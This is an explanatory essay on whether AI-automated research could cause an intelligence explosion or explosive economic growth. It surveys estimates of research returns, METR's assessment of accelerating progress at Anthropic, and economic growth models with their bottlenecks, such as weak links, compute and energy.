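The third premise rests on what Chalmers called the proportionality thesis, that gains in intelligence always bring proportional gains in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each machine designs a successor 10% more intelligent than itself, the machine after 50 generations is 117 times as intelligent as the first. Chalmers saw that the thesis might fail and that the gains might shrink from one machine to the next, a possibility Good's argument left open.

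Chalmers thought the gains in intelligence were more likely to grow. He argued that Alan Turing's abilities differed only modestly from an average person's, yet Turing's designs led to the computer and the average person's led to nothing of importance. That is one example from the beginning of a field, when the easy discoveries had not yet been made. It is also unclear what "10% more intelligent" means. Chalmers allowed for this by pointing out that his argument works for any ability, as long as having more of it makes a system proportionally better at creating systems with that ability, but someone still has to find and measure such an ability.

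### Thorstad's objections

David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, argues in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024) that nobody has given good enough reasons to expect machine intelligence to grow at an accelerating rate until it exceeds ours by orders of magnitude. He considers this an extraordinary claim that needs correspondingly strong evidence. He also gives four reasons to expect growth to slow down.

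One is that good ideas get harder to find. Doubling the number of transistors on a chip now takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s, according to the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues. However, an 18-fold increase is only about four doublings of research effort, and over the same four decades the number of transistors doubled about twenty times. Each doubling of effort therefore bought nearly five doublings of the result. If chips had designed their own successors at that rate of return, progress would have accelerated. (Bloom's measure of research effort also reflects spending on equipment, so the return to extra researchers alone would be lower.)

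Thorstad also expects bottlenecks, because speeding up most of a process achieves little if one step stays slow. This is a serious objection to any model in which AI does only some of the research, though how serious depends on how quickly the human share shrinks, which is an empirical question. His third reason is that physical limits, such as the size of atoms and the supply of energy, must eventually stop the growth. That is true, but nothing suggests that these limits are close to human intelligence.

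Finally, Thorstad points out that exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear improvement in fields such as chess and weather forecasting. But a linear rise in a player's chess rating means exponential growth in their odds of beating a given opponent, which weakens the chess example. The objection also applies mainly to faster hardware, while most researchers who now expect an explosion think better software alone could cause one.

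His demand for evidence is reasonable, and when he wrote, there was little to offer beyond analogies and historical trends. Researchers have since begun to measure the feedback loop. They also usually mean something smaller by "intelligence explosion" than Thorstad does. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) defines it as an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of advances into months or less. Such an acceleration could happen and end long before machines exceeded us by the margin Thorstad has in mind.

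### Estimates of the returns to research

Chan wrote the paper with Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, senior staff at OpenAI and Anthropic, and others. They start from how much AI research machines already do. At Anthropic, AI wrote a few percent of the approved code in January 2025 and more than 80% in May 2026. The share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August.

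If machines took over the rest, they could do the work of about 20 million researchers. OpenAI can generate about 10 trillion tokens (short pieces of text) a day. In one set of tests, AI models used about 500,000 tokens on research tasks of up to eight hours, roughly a researcher's working day. Dividing the first figure by the second gives the 20 million, and Chan and colleagues put the plausible range at 2 million to 200 million. The estimate assumes that AI systems as good as expert researchers would cost no more to run than today's systems do.

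Whether so many researchers would keep progress accelerating depends on r, the returns to research effort. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill estimated r in 2025 for three fields of AI research. They compared past efficiency improvements with growth in the research workforce, measured by the number of different people who had published papers in each field. Their central estimates are between 1.2 and 1.9, and progress accelerates when r is above 1.

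The 90% ranges around these estimates are wide: 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21. In two of the three fields, the range includes values below 1, at which progress would fade. The method also has known biases. Computing power grew quickly throughout the period, and some of the progress credited to better software may have depended on that growth, which would make the estimates of r too high. But most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's initial training, which could make them too low.

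The estimate of r depends heavily on the data, as a rough calculation shows. When research effort grows steadily, r equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort. Cunningham and colleagues collect published figures for both. Staff numbers at the leading companies grew two- to threefold a year, so suppose that research effort grew 2.5-fold a year.

| Estimate of yearly growth in efficiency | What it covers | Implied r |
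|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | Initial training of small models | 0.4 |
| 2.5-fold | Initial training of the largest models | 1.0 |
| 3-fold | Initial training | 1.2 |
| 3.5-fold | The whole development process | 1.4 |
| 10-fold | The whole development process | 2.5 |

These values are based on people as the only input. The total stock of AI chips grew about 3.3-fold a year. If computing power for experiments also counts as research effort and grew that fast, all the values fall.

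Chan and colleagues use the averages of Ho and Whitfill's estimates to calculate that, if machines did all the research, progress would become ten times as fast after about 17 months. This assumes that r stays constant while efficiency rises several hundredfold, and that nothing else holds research back.

### What else could hold research back

#### Computing power for experiments

Researchers need computing power to test their ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used only about 10% of its research computing power in 2024 on final training runs and the rest on experiments and other development. Nobody has established whether a test on a small model shows what will work on a large one. If experiments have to grow in step with the largest training runs, the limited data suggest that better software alone could not cause an explosion. More efficient software would not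 remove this limit, because it would reduce the computing power needed for experiments and training runs in the same proportion. But if small experiments are informative enough, millions of artificial researchers could make good use of a fixed stock of chips. An attempt to measure how well labour can substitute for experiments, using changes in their relative prices, was inconclusive.

#### Data

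Forecasts suggest that the supply of text on the Internet will grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress after 2028. Developers have got around this in mathematics and programming, where a model can attempt a problem, check the answer and learn from the result. The same method suits part of AI research, because an agent can change a training program and see whether it runs faster. It is an assumption that the method will work equally well for research questions that have no quick test. In biology, progress may have to wait for slow and expensive physical experiments.

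#### Tasks that resist automation

There are almost no measurements of what could limit an intelligence explosion. Theoretical work shows that an explosion is possible even when some tasks are hard to automate, provided AI takes over the others fast enough. But Chan and colleagues found no data on which tasks will remain difficult or how much they would slow everything else. They report that OpenAI's GPT-6 failed some of the company's debugging tasks, which experienced researchers can complete in hours or days.

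#### Long training runs

The 17-month calculation is hard to reconcile with the length of the largest training runs, which can take three months or more. In the calculation, the pace of progress first doubles after about nine months. By then efficiency is doubling roughly every ten weeks, which is already shorter than such a run. By the time progress is ten times as fast, efficiency doubles every two weeks. Developers can keep improving a model after its initial training, and more efficient training shortens the runs, but there is no direct evidence of how much either would help. The later part of the calculation is therefore much less believable than the beginning.

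### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most direct evidence on whether the loop is already speeding up progress comes from METR, the organisation behind the time-horizon measure. Anthropic let METR's researchers examine internal data on AI performance, training, staff numbers and AI use between 12 August and 29 October 2026. They also interviewed about fifteen employees. According to the Associated Press article *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026), METR accepts no payment for such work, though the companies involved give it free use of their models.

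METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the calculation, which uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single scale that combines scores on many tests. Scores on the index rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

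Other reasonable ways of analysing the same scores give anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers lowers the estimate to 1.4. Models also already score almost full marks on many of Anthropic's tests. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the public models alone could fit a single jump followed by progress at the old rate, but that this explanation fails once unreleased models are included.

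The public cannot check the rest of the case. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help competitors move faster. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. That is perhaps the most important finding about a possible explosion, but Anthropic redacted the details of the bottlenecks. Midway through the assessment, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable.

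#### How much of the acceleration is due to AI

METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration, but called this very uncertain. It was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training was not the cause, but companies also use computing power for experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers suddenly work faster has a strong incentive to give them more computing power. In the formula he uses, software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × computing power^0.45. Doubling both inputs doubles the rate of progress, but doubling labour alone raises it by only 46%. After accounting for this extra computing power, he estimates that AI caused less than half of the acceleration.

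Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, goes further and suggests that research labour has become about ten times as productive. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. She reasons that better algorithms are only one source of progress, so doubling overall progress requires algorithms to improve two to three times as fast. If researchers and experiments matter equally, research labour must then have become four to nine times as productive, and she raises the figure to about ten because ideas also get harder to find. Anthropic's staff informally report that AI makes them about twelve times as productive, which is close to her estimate, but self-reports are weak evidence. In a trial that METR ran in 2025, experienced programmers believed AI had made them 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower. And if Tadepalli is right that experiments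 expanded as well, the gain in labour productivity needed to explain the acceleration is much smaller than tenfold.

Random assignment avoids the problem with self-reports. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants were randomly assigned one of two Anthropic models and had eight hours to make a training program run faster. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with the older Opus 4.6 achieved in the full eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The study covers only one task, with an easily measured result, and it compares a newer model with an older one rather than AI with no AI.

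### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". According to Cotra's summary, the company meets the threshold if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and if automation is a plausible cause.

In August, Anthropic said in a public document that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the private version of the document was less definite, and that METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the indicators in it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that Anthropic's mid-July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the early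 warning threshold.

On 10 November, Anthropic announced in a filing for its stock market launch that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the company's explanation that the decision was "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", and not on what it had observed from current models. A day earlier, the company had written that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain. The two statements are compatible because one is about a single model and the other about where the research is heading. Anthropic's announcement is therefore a forecast, and little of the evidence behind it is public.

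### Google DeepMind's steady trend

Google DeepMind reported in October that its progress had not sped up significantly, although AI wrote most of its production code. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), the company's internal capability index had risen steadily, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, and the company attributed this to more computing power and investment in its organisation. Yet in an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains.

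These statements can all be true. Anthropic and Google DeepMind use different indices, and one may have automated more of its research than the other. A month is also a long time at the current pace. Perhaps more importantly, AI can contribute a great deal to progress without speeding it up. At Google DeepMind, it may be supplying the extra research effort needed to keep the trend steady as ideas get harder to find. Kavukcuoglu may also have been using "recursive self-improvement" in the loose sense of AI helping to build its successors, which does not imply acceleration.

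### Acceleration without an explosion

Even a real doubling of the pace does not show that an explosion has begun. Cunningham and colleagues estimated that for progress to keep accelerating without growth in staff or computing power, each one-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive. They put the actual figure at about 9% since coding agents appeared, based on engineers' reports of how much AI helped them, and thought it was rising.

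A figure of 9% is 60% of the required strength. At that strength, an improvement of one unit leads to another 0.6, then 0.36 and so on, for a total of 2.5. If staff and computing power kept growing as before, the feedback would eventually make progress 2.5 times as fast as without AI's help, and the pace would then stay there. So a loop too weak to explode could produce an acceleration as large as the one METR measured. Telling it apart from a loop strong enough to explode would require measuring whether the pace keeps rising after it has doubled, and by how much for each further gain in capability.

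Chan and colleagues' definition of an intelligence explosion requires years of progress in months. Anthropic made two years of progress in one year, so no explosion has happened yet by that definition. Chan and colleagues judge that the productivity gains are not yet large enough to set one off but are probably getting close. METR likewise found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without people, though Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life".

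### What informed people expect

Severin Field and colleagues interviewed 25 researchers from leading AI companies and universities in August and September 2025. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The group broadly agreed that AI would go from assisting developers to working as a developer itself, but not on what would happen next. Researchers at universities were more sceptical of explosive growth than those at the companies. Company researchers see evidence that outsiders don't, but their careers, and often the value of their shares, also depend on rapid progress, so it is hard to know how much weight to give this difference.

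Those interviews all took place before the acceleration that METR measured, which surprised even some specialists. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. After the report, Cotra wrote that a naive extrapolation, in which each speed-up leads to another, implies superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz quotes a projection by the writer Benjamin Todd that Anthropic's Claude models will lead the company's research by mid-2027 and may do nearly all of it by the end of that year. Chan and colleagues extrapolate from METR's time horizon, which has doubled about every three months since 2024, and tentatively expect AI to complete months-long research projects by mid-2028. These forecasts all assume that a recent trend will continue, but one of the bottlenecks could interrupt it.

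Early in 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thought superintelligence was at least the better part of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, on 13 November, he predicted that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. A major reason for the change was AI's rapid progress in mathematics. That progress is good evidence against the idea that AI can only repeat what people already know. It is weaker evidence about AI research, because a computer can check a proof in minutes, while testing an idea for a better model may take a long and expensive training run.

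Ege Erdil, a researcher who has long argued that limited computing power for experiments would hold back a software explosion, expects a longer wait. In a debate Patel published on 27 November, Erdil gave a median date of 2040 for the full automation of work and about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029.

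## How could automation make economic growth explode, and what might stop it?

Economists who write about an economic singularity usually mean a growth rate that rises without limit. (Other writers use the phrase for the point at which most people can no longer earn a living by working.) The world economy has lately grown by about 3% a year. Growth at a steady rate like this is exponential and never reaches a singularity.

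Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, distinguish two kinds of growth explosion. In a Type I explosion, the growth rate rises without bound but is finite at every date. In a Type II explosion, output becomes infinite in finite time, as the hyperbola 1/(1 − t) does. They think Kurzweil expects the first type and Vinge the second, although Vinge said he did not claim that anything becomes infinite. Trammell and Korinek, in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, write that in standard growth models AI could also raise the growth rate once and for all, as the Industrial Revolution did, or even lower it.

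No one can observe an infinite growth rate, so forecasters need a threshold. In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) call growth explosive if world output in some year is at least 30% above its highest level in any earlier year. They compare with the earlier peak so that recovery from a crash doesn't count. At 30% a year, output doubles every 2.6 years, compared with 23 years at 3%. After reviewing three arguments for such growth and nine against, Erdil and Besiroglu give about even odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth before 2100.

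### Machines in place of workers

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2017), the Yale economist William Nordhaus built one of the simplest models of how computers could make economic growth explode. Its two inputs are labour, which grows slowly or not at all, and information capital (computers and software), whose productivity rises quickly. People save a fixed share of output and invest it in more information capital. Effective capital, which is the amount of capital multiplied by its productivity, soon far outgrows labour.

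What happens next depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily capital can replace labour. The table shows an example in which labour stays at 1 unit and the two inputs have equal weight.

| Effective capital | Output if σ = 0.5 | Output if σ = 1 | Output if σ = 1.25 | Capital's share of income if σ = 1.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 10 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 3.6 | 61% |
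| 1,000 | 2.0 | 32 | 96 | 80% |
| 1,000,000 | 2.0 | 1,000 | 42,000 | 94% |

If σ is 0.5, output equals 2/(1/capital + 1/labour). With labour fixed at 1, output can never exceed 2, because extra computers are little use without people to work with them. As capital grows, its share of income shrinks towards zero, and scarce labour limits growth. If σ is 1, capital's share stays constant, and the growth rate is constant in the long run.

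When the elasticity of substitution is above 1, capital's share of income rises towards 100%, and output becomes almost proportional to effective capital. Nordhaus describes this economy as information capital producing more information capital. Suppose each unit of capital yields 10% more output every year, and people reinvest a fixed share of that output. If this reinvestment adds 5 percentage points to growth now, it will add 10 points in seven years and 20 in fourteen.

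Nordhaus simulated this with constant labour, capital productivity rising by 10% a year and σ at 1.25. His chart of the growth rate ends at 200% a year, and the curve leaves it after about 70 years. Growth passes 20% a year, the level at which he would say that the Singularity has arrived, at about the time capital's share of income reaches 80%. Slower gains in productivity would delay all this greatly. (His own tests on American data led him to conclude that the Singularity was not near.)

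This is a Type I explosion. The growth rate grows exponentially, so output follows a double exponential like Kurzweil's and stays finite at every date. This follows from the assumption that the productivity of capital rises by 10% a year, whatever happens in the rest of the economy.

Explosive growth might not require better technology, because a company could buy more AI workers as soon as it had the money. Erdil and Besiroglu estimated that an AI system that does the work of one average American would cost about $15,000. They got this figure by dividing a best guess at the brain's computing speed by the computing power that a dollar bought. At that price, an economy whose technology stayed the same would grow by more than 30% a year if it invested a fifth of its output, which many countries already do.

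The result depends heavily on the figure of $15,000 per worker. At $50,000, Erdil and Besiroglu's formula requires the economy to invest almost half its output, and at $150,000, all of it. The estimate also assumes that the software is as efficient as the brain and can do the full range of human work. But they found that taking a few years to build the AI workers reduced growth only slightly.

### Output that pays for research

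A Type II explosion becomes possible if machines also do research, because a larger economy can then fund more research, which makes productivity rise faster.

The usual objection is that ideas get harder to find. Aghion and colleagues compare research to fishing and write that AI may be a better fisherman but "would not change what is in the pond". Erdil and Besiroglu cite an estimate that r, the returns to research effort, is 0.32 for the whole American economy. At that value, doubling research effort eventually improves technology by only about 25%. If better technology is the only thing that feeds back into research, 0.32 is far too low for progress to accelerate, because r has to be above 1.

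But some output also goes into building more machines. If machines do all the work in factories and laboratories, doubling investment doubles the number of machines and makes technology 25% better, so output becomes 2.5 times as large. That is more than enough to sustain the doubled investment, so growth accelerates even though ideas keep getting harder to find.

Automation need not be complete for this to happen. Aghion and colleagues worked out the condition for an economy in which σ is 1. If a is the automated share of goods production and b is the automated share of research, it amounts to

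r × b > 1 − a

so the automated part of research, weighted by its returns, must outweigh the part of production that still needs people. The next table applies the condition with r at 0.32.

| Goods production automated (a) | Research automated (b) | r × b | 1 − a | Explosion? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 40% | 0.13 | 0.60 | No |
| 40% | 100% | 0.32 | 0.60 | No |
| 70% | 100% | 0.32 | 0.30 | Yes |
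| 80% | 80% | 0.26 | 0.20 | Yes |

The first row is roughly where the United States is now if capital's share of income, about 40%, measures how much of production machines do. The second shows that automating every laboratory would not be enough by itself. (The published proof of the condition contained a mistake, which the economist Philip Trammell found and corrected. Charles Jones's annotated copy of the chapter also links to a proof by ChatGPT 5.2 Pro.)

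The value of r differs greatly between fields. Returns in AI software seem to be much higher than 0.32, and better software can speed up research on chips, drugs or batteries. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (2026), Davidson, Halperin and colleagues therefore model research as a network of sectors with two feedback loops. In the technological loop, progress in each research sector can make research in the others more productive. In the economic loop, higher output provides more income to fund research. Growth explodes if the two loops together are strong enough to overcome the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas.

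A network of feedback loops can accelerate progress even if one of its loops would fade alone. Suppose a 1% improvement in software leads, through software research, to a further 0.8%, so that the gains from this loop shrink each time. Suppose the same 1% also makes chips 0.6% better, and each 1% improvement in chips makes software 0.5% better. Chips then add 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3%, which brings the total to 1.1%, and progress accelerates. Forethought's *Once AI Research Is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* gives rough odds that each loop can sustain acceleration by itself: about 50% for software, 65% for better chip technology and 80% for producing more chips. The loops most likely to do so are also the slowest, because they involve factories.

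In a simulation based on recent trends in AI progress, Davidson and colleagues assumed that machines do all software research and only 5% of the work in other sectors. The model reached a singularity within six years, but those six years start from a level of automation that no AI company has reached. The estimate also comes from smooth equations, so Ord's objection about training times applies to it too.

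The simulation also requires AI that speeds up research in general. Cunningham and colleagues warn that progress might accelerate only in "narrow" capabilities, such as making AI programs run more efficiently, which is easy to measure and practise. The "broad" capabilities that most jobs require might improve much more slowly. AI research could then explode with only modest effects on the rest of the economy.

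### Work that produces training data

Farboodi, Koh and Xia (2026), in *Data-Driven Automation*, describe a loop that doesn't need researchers. AI systems learn from records of people and machines at work. Each time someone performs a task, they add data that makes machines better at it, until eventually a machine takes over the task and produces more data itself. Companies have begun to collect such records deliberately. Farboodi and colleagues cite a report that Meta would capture its employees' mouse movements and keystrokes to train AI.

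With a fixed stock of machines, the loop is slow. In the cases where automation eventually reaches every task, the share of tasks that people do falls as a power of time. For example, if this share were inversely proportional to time and stood at 10% after ten years, it would be 5% after twenty years and reach 1% only after a hundred. People keep these last tasks because they still do them more cheaply than machines with little data.

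Farboodi and colleagues prove that if the economy can also invest in more machines, output becomes infinite in a finite time, even if extra data brings steeply diminishing returns. The proof resembles the step from exponential to hyperbolic growth. Once machines do nearly everything, output is roughly their number times their productivity. Data makes productivity rise with some power of output, so the growth rate of output increases as output rises.

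Unlike Nordhaus, they did not have to assume that machine productivity rises steadily or that σ is above 1. Within any one task, a machine can fully replace a person once it has enough data. As more tasks reach that point, capital becomes a better substitute for labour across the economy, even if the tasks themselves are poor substitutes for one another. So a low σ today doesn't rule out explosive growth later.

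Output could take centuries to become infinite, even if it does so in a finite time. Suppose that ten times as much output makes machines only 26% more productive, and that growth starts at 3% a year. The simplest equation with these properties, dY/dt = 0.03 × Y^1.1, reaches infinity after about 333 years. The proof also assumes that data never goes out of date and that tasks are all alike, so that none is permanently beyond machines. The argument would fail if machines could never learn some essential task, however much data they had.

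### Weak links

The most important objection to all these models goes back to the American economist William Baumol. In the 1960s he pointed out that a string quartet needs as many players and as many minutes as it did in Beethoven's day. As other goods get cheaper, concerts become relatively expensive, and if people still want them, concerts take a growing share of spending, an effect known as Baumol's cost disease. An economy's growth can therefore come to depend on the things it cannot improve, even if it becomes extremely good at others.

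Consumers might instead switch to whatever is getting cheaper. Nordhaus calls this "cost euphoria" and shows that it can't produce a singularity by itself, because total consumption would at best eventually grow as fast as the fastest-improving sector.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, apply the same idea to all the tasks involved in production. They call tasks "weak links" when σ between them is below 1, because no amount of one can make up for a lack of another. Suppose an economy only designs and builds houses, with σ at 0.5 and each task accounting for half of costs. If software increases design output tenfold while building stays the same, total output rises by a factor of 1.8. A hundredfold increase in design raises it by a factor of 1.98, and infinite design would only double it.

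Their general formula for the gain from infinite productivity in some tasks is (1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ)), where s is those tasks' initial share of costs.

| σ between tasks | Software (2% of GDP) | Cognitive labour (one-third of GDP) | 95% of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.01 times | 1.19 times | 3.6 times |
| 0.5 | 1.02 times | 1.5 times | 20 times |
| 0.75 | 1.06 times | 3.4 times | 8,000 times |
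| 0.9 | 1.2 times | 38 times | about 500 billion times |

Jones and Tonetti prefer a σ of 0.3. With that value, infinitely productive machines for every job a person can do at a computer would make the country only about a fifth richer. This calculation leaves out what the displaced workers do next. If they all moved into the remaining human jobs and doubled the output there, the gain would be about 48%. That is still far from explosive growth, but the table shows that the gain depends heavily on σ, particularly when machines do most of the work.

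An intelligence explosion might therefore leave most of the economy almost unchanged. Aghion and colleagues consider a superintelligence whose cognitive ability becomes infinite. If physical tasks are essential, its direct effect on output may be modest, and output explodes only if the superintelligence can also find ways to make physical work improve ever faster.

Weak links can keep growth steady even when nearly all tasks are automated. In another of their examples, machines take over a fixed fraction of the remaining human tasks every year, so the share of tasks that people do shrinks towards zero. But the automated goods become so cheap that they make up only about a third of the economy, and the few remaining human tasks make up the rest.

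#### How long weak links could delay an explosion

Weak links stop limiting growth once machines take them over. Jones and Tonetti's full model includes this process in both production and research, and they simulated it at two speeds.

In the first scenario, automation continues as it has across American business since 1950. Growth rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13% higher than if growth had not accelerated. Whether machines can eventually do every task has no visible effect on growth for about 75 years, although in the very long run it determines whether growth explodes or fades.

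In the second simulation, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Growth passes 6% a year by 2030 and nears 10% by 2040. Income becomes infinite shortly before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. The simulation starts in 2020, and Jones and Tonetti attribute the delay of about 40 years before the singularity to the weak links, which machines must take over first.

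The first simulation is closer to an explosion than its slow start suggests. Jones and Tonetti summarise the strength of all the feedback in one number, which has to exceed 1 for growth to explode without a growing population. They put it at 0.95, at which growth would very slowly approach 19% a year. At 0.9, their formula gives 9%. They based their estimates of past automation on ChatGPT's judgement of which tasks machines took over and when, which they call a "heroic measurement", so we can't be very confident that the number is 0.95 rather than 1.

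*A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) concludes that growth will accelerate only when machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links. Jones adds that weak links may delay the benefits of AI but make its dangers arrive sooner. AI that excels only at software could do serious harm by breaking into the financial system, because damaging one link can break a whole chain.

Critics mainly dispute the speed of automation. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) expects growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, compared with 13% in the fastest scenario in the version of Jones and Tonetti's paper it discusses. Its forecast is higher because it expects automation to come earlier than Jones is willing to consider. Davidson and colleagues likewise find that bottlenecks don't prevent an explosion if machines take over new tasks fast enough, and Tadepalli found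 much the same for AI research alone.

These forecasts differ so much partly because they extend different trends. Davidson and colleagues extend the recent progress of AI, and Jones and Tonetti extend the automation of particular industries over several decades. The recent trend is the better guide to tasks that AI can practise on a computer, but the older one is probably better for nursing, plumbing and construction, where a machine also needs a body that somebody has to build and pay for.

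#### Acemoglu's estimate of 2024

A simpler reason to expect little growth, separate from weak links, is that AI may not be useful for many tasks. In 2024 the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu estimated that over the next decade AI would add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to the growth of total factor productivity, the part of growth that extra labour and capital don't explain. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of his figures and arrived at 0.7 points. Over ten years, AI would raise productivity by about 1% on the first estimate and about 7% on the second.

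Neither estimate involves explosive growth. Both forecasts cover a single decade and were made when AI agents could do far less than they can now. Neither sets an upper limit on growth if machines could do most jobs. Acemoglu's figure is now useful mainly as a record of how little a leading economist expected from AI in 2024.

### Energy, matter and land

Natural laws might preserve a weak link even after machines have replaced every worker. Aghion and colleagues contrast computers, which have become about 100 billion times faster since the Second World War, with power stations, whose efficiency has improved only modestly. Carnot's theorem, a result of thermodynamics, limits how much of a power station's heat can become useful work, however intelligent its designers are. If output depends on such processes, growth will eventually depend on how fast they can improve.

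Nordhaus replied that the resources needed per unit of output can in principle fall as fast as output grows. For example, ENIAC, one of the first electronic computers, needed about ten trillion times as much energy per calculation as a desktop computer of 2017. But computing is the only industry where such gains have been possible. Melting a tonne of steel or lifting a tonne of concrete takes a minimum amount of energy, and many industrial processes are already much closer to their minimum than ENIAC was.

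Erdil and Besiroglu complain that people who raise physical limits seldom calculate how much growth those limits would allow. Energy use provides a rough estimate. Humanity uses about 20 terawatts, and the Earth receives about 170,000 terawatts of sunlight. If energy use grew in step with output at 30% a year, it would match all of that sunlight in about 35 years, when output would be more than 8,000 times today's. Physical limits therefore rule out a literal Type II explosion and would end a Type I explosion on one planet fairly soon, but they allow several decades of explosive growth.

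The pace at which people can build power stations and mines is a more immediate concern than the supply of sunlight. Erdil and Besiroglu think that land, energy and capital, among other inputs, may be hard to expand quickly, and they consider this a real reason to doubt that growth will explode. Cunningham and colleagues think shortages of power or capital may slow the growth of computing. Robots could speed up construction, but someone would first have to build enough of them.

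### Regulation and slow adoption

Governments could prevent explosive growth by restricting AI. Erdil and Besiroglu take this possibility seriously, but think it would generally require lasting cooperation between countries. A country that broke the agreement would gain enormously. Training a given AI system also gets cheaper every year, so more and more people would have to obey the rules.

Their argument is strongest against a worldwide ban on advanced AI and weaker against ordinary rules, which need no treaty. If each country keeps its own requirements for medical trials, building permits or professional licences, and those activities are weak links, growth could stay low everywhere without anyone deciding to stop it. But one large country that relaxed its rules could grow explosively by itself, and its neighbours would find it hard not to follow.

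Businesses may also be slow to use what is already available. An early reader of Nordhaus's paper objected that firms needed years or decades to learn how to use steam and electricity. Nordhaus answered that those technologies multiplied the work of people, whereas superintelligent machines would replace the intelligence that makes human labour special. When an airline goes from two pilots to one, each pilot's productivity doubles. When it goes from one to none, output per pilot becomes infinite. (That infinity comes from dividing by zero pilots, and the plane carries no more passengers than before.)

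A better reply to the objection is that AI could help with its own adoption. People had to redesign factories around electric motors, but capable AI agents could redesign a company's work around AI. New technology also creates new tasks, which in the past have given people work as machines took over the old ones. Nordhaus expected that superintelligent machines would automate tasks faster than innovation could create new ones.

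Some customers may prefer human workers, but Erdil and Besiroglu doubt that this would hold back growth much if AI could flexibly do almost any job. The preference could matter more for work whose value depends on who does it, such as professional sport or the care of small children. If people spent most of their income on such work, Baumol's cost disease would return.

Very rapid innovation could also undermine itself. Aghion and colleagues describe an economy in which machines do the first step of every invention and people must do the second. As the first step gets faster, new products replace old ones sooner, so inventors have less time to profit from each one. In the limit, people have no reason to do the second step, and growth tapers off. This applies only while research needs people who work for profit. Governments could pay them directly, as they already pay for much basic science.

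## Do economic data show a singularity approaching?

An economy approaching explosive growth should look different from a steadily growing one some time before the explosion. Nordhaus derived six such differences from his model, in which computers and software replace labour, and looked for each in American data in a draft of January 2017. He hoped economists could use such tests to keep "a running scoreboard" of whether growth was stagnating, steady or accelerating.

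### Nordhaus's six tests

The first test was whether the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is above 1, as an explosion in the model requires. Nordhaus reviewed earlier estimates and found that the American figure was close to 1, but that nobody could reliably tell whether it was above or below. Information capital alone seemed to replace other inputs more easily, though this may not hold for equipment after 2000. He called the result ambiguous.

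The model also predicts that productivity will grow ever faster. Total factor productivity growth in the United States instead peaked in the 1950s and averaged 1.0% a year from 2000 to 2014. Nordhaus counted this as clear evidence against an approaching singularity, but noted that faster growth would have been only weak evidence for one, since productivity can speed up for other reasons.

If a singularity is approaching, capital's share of income should climb towards 100%. The share was about 40% and had risen by nearly half a percentage point a year since 2000, so this test was positive. At that pace it would reach 80% in about 2100, give or take 20 years. In his simulation, growth passes 20% a year at that level. Nobody knew why the share was rising, but some economists suspected that much of the increase came from housing or measurement errors.

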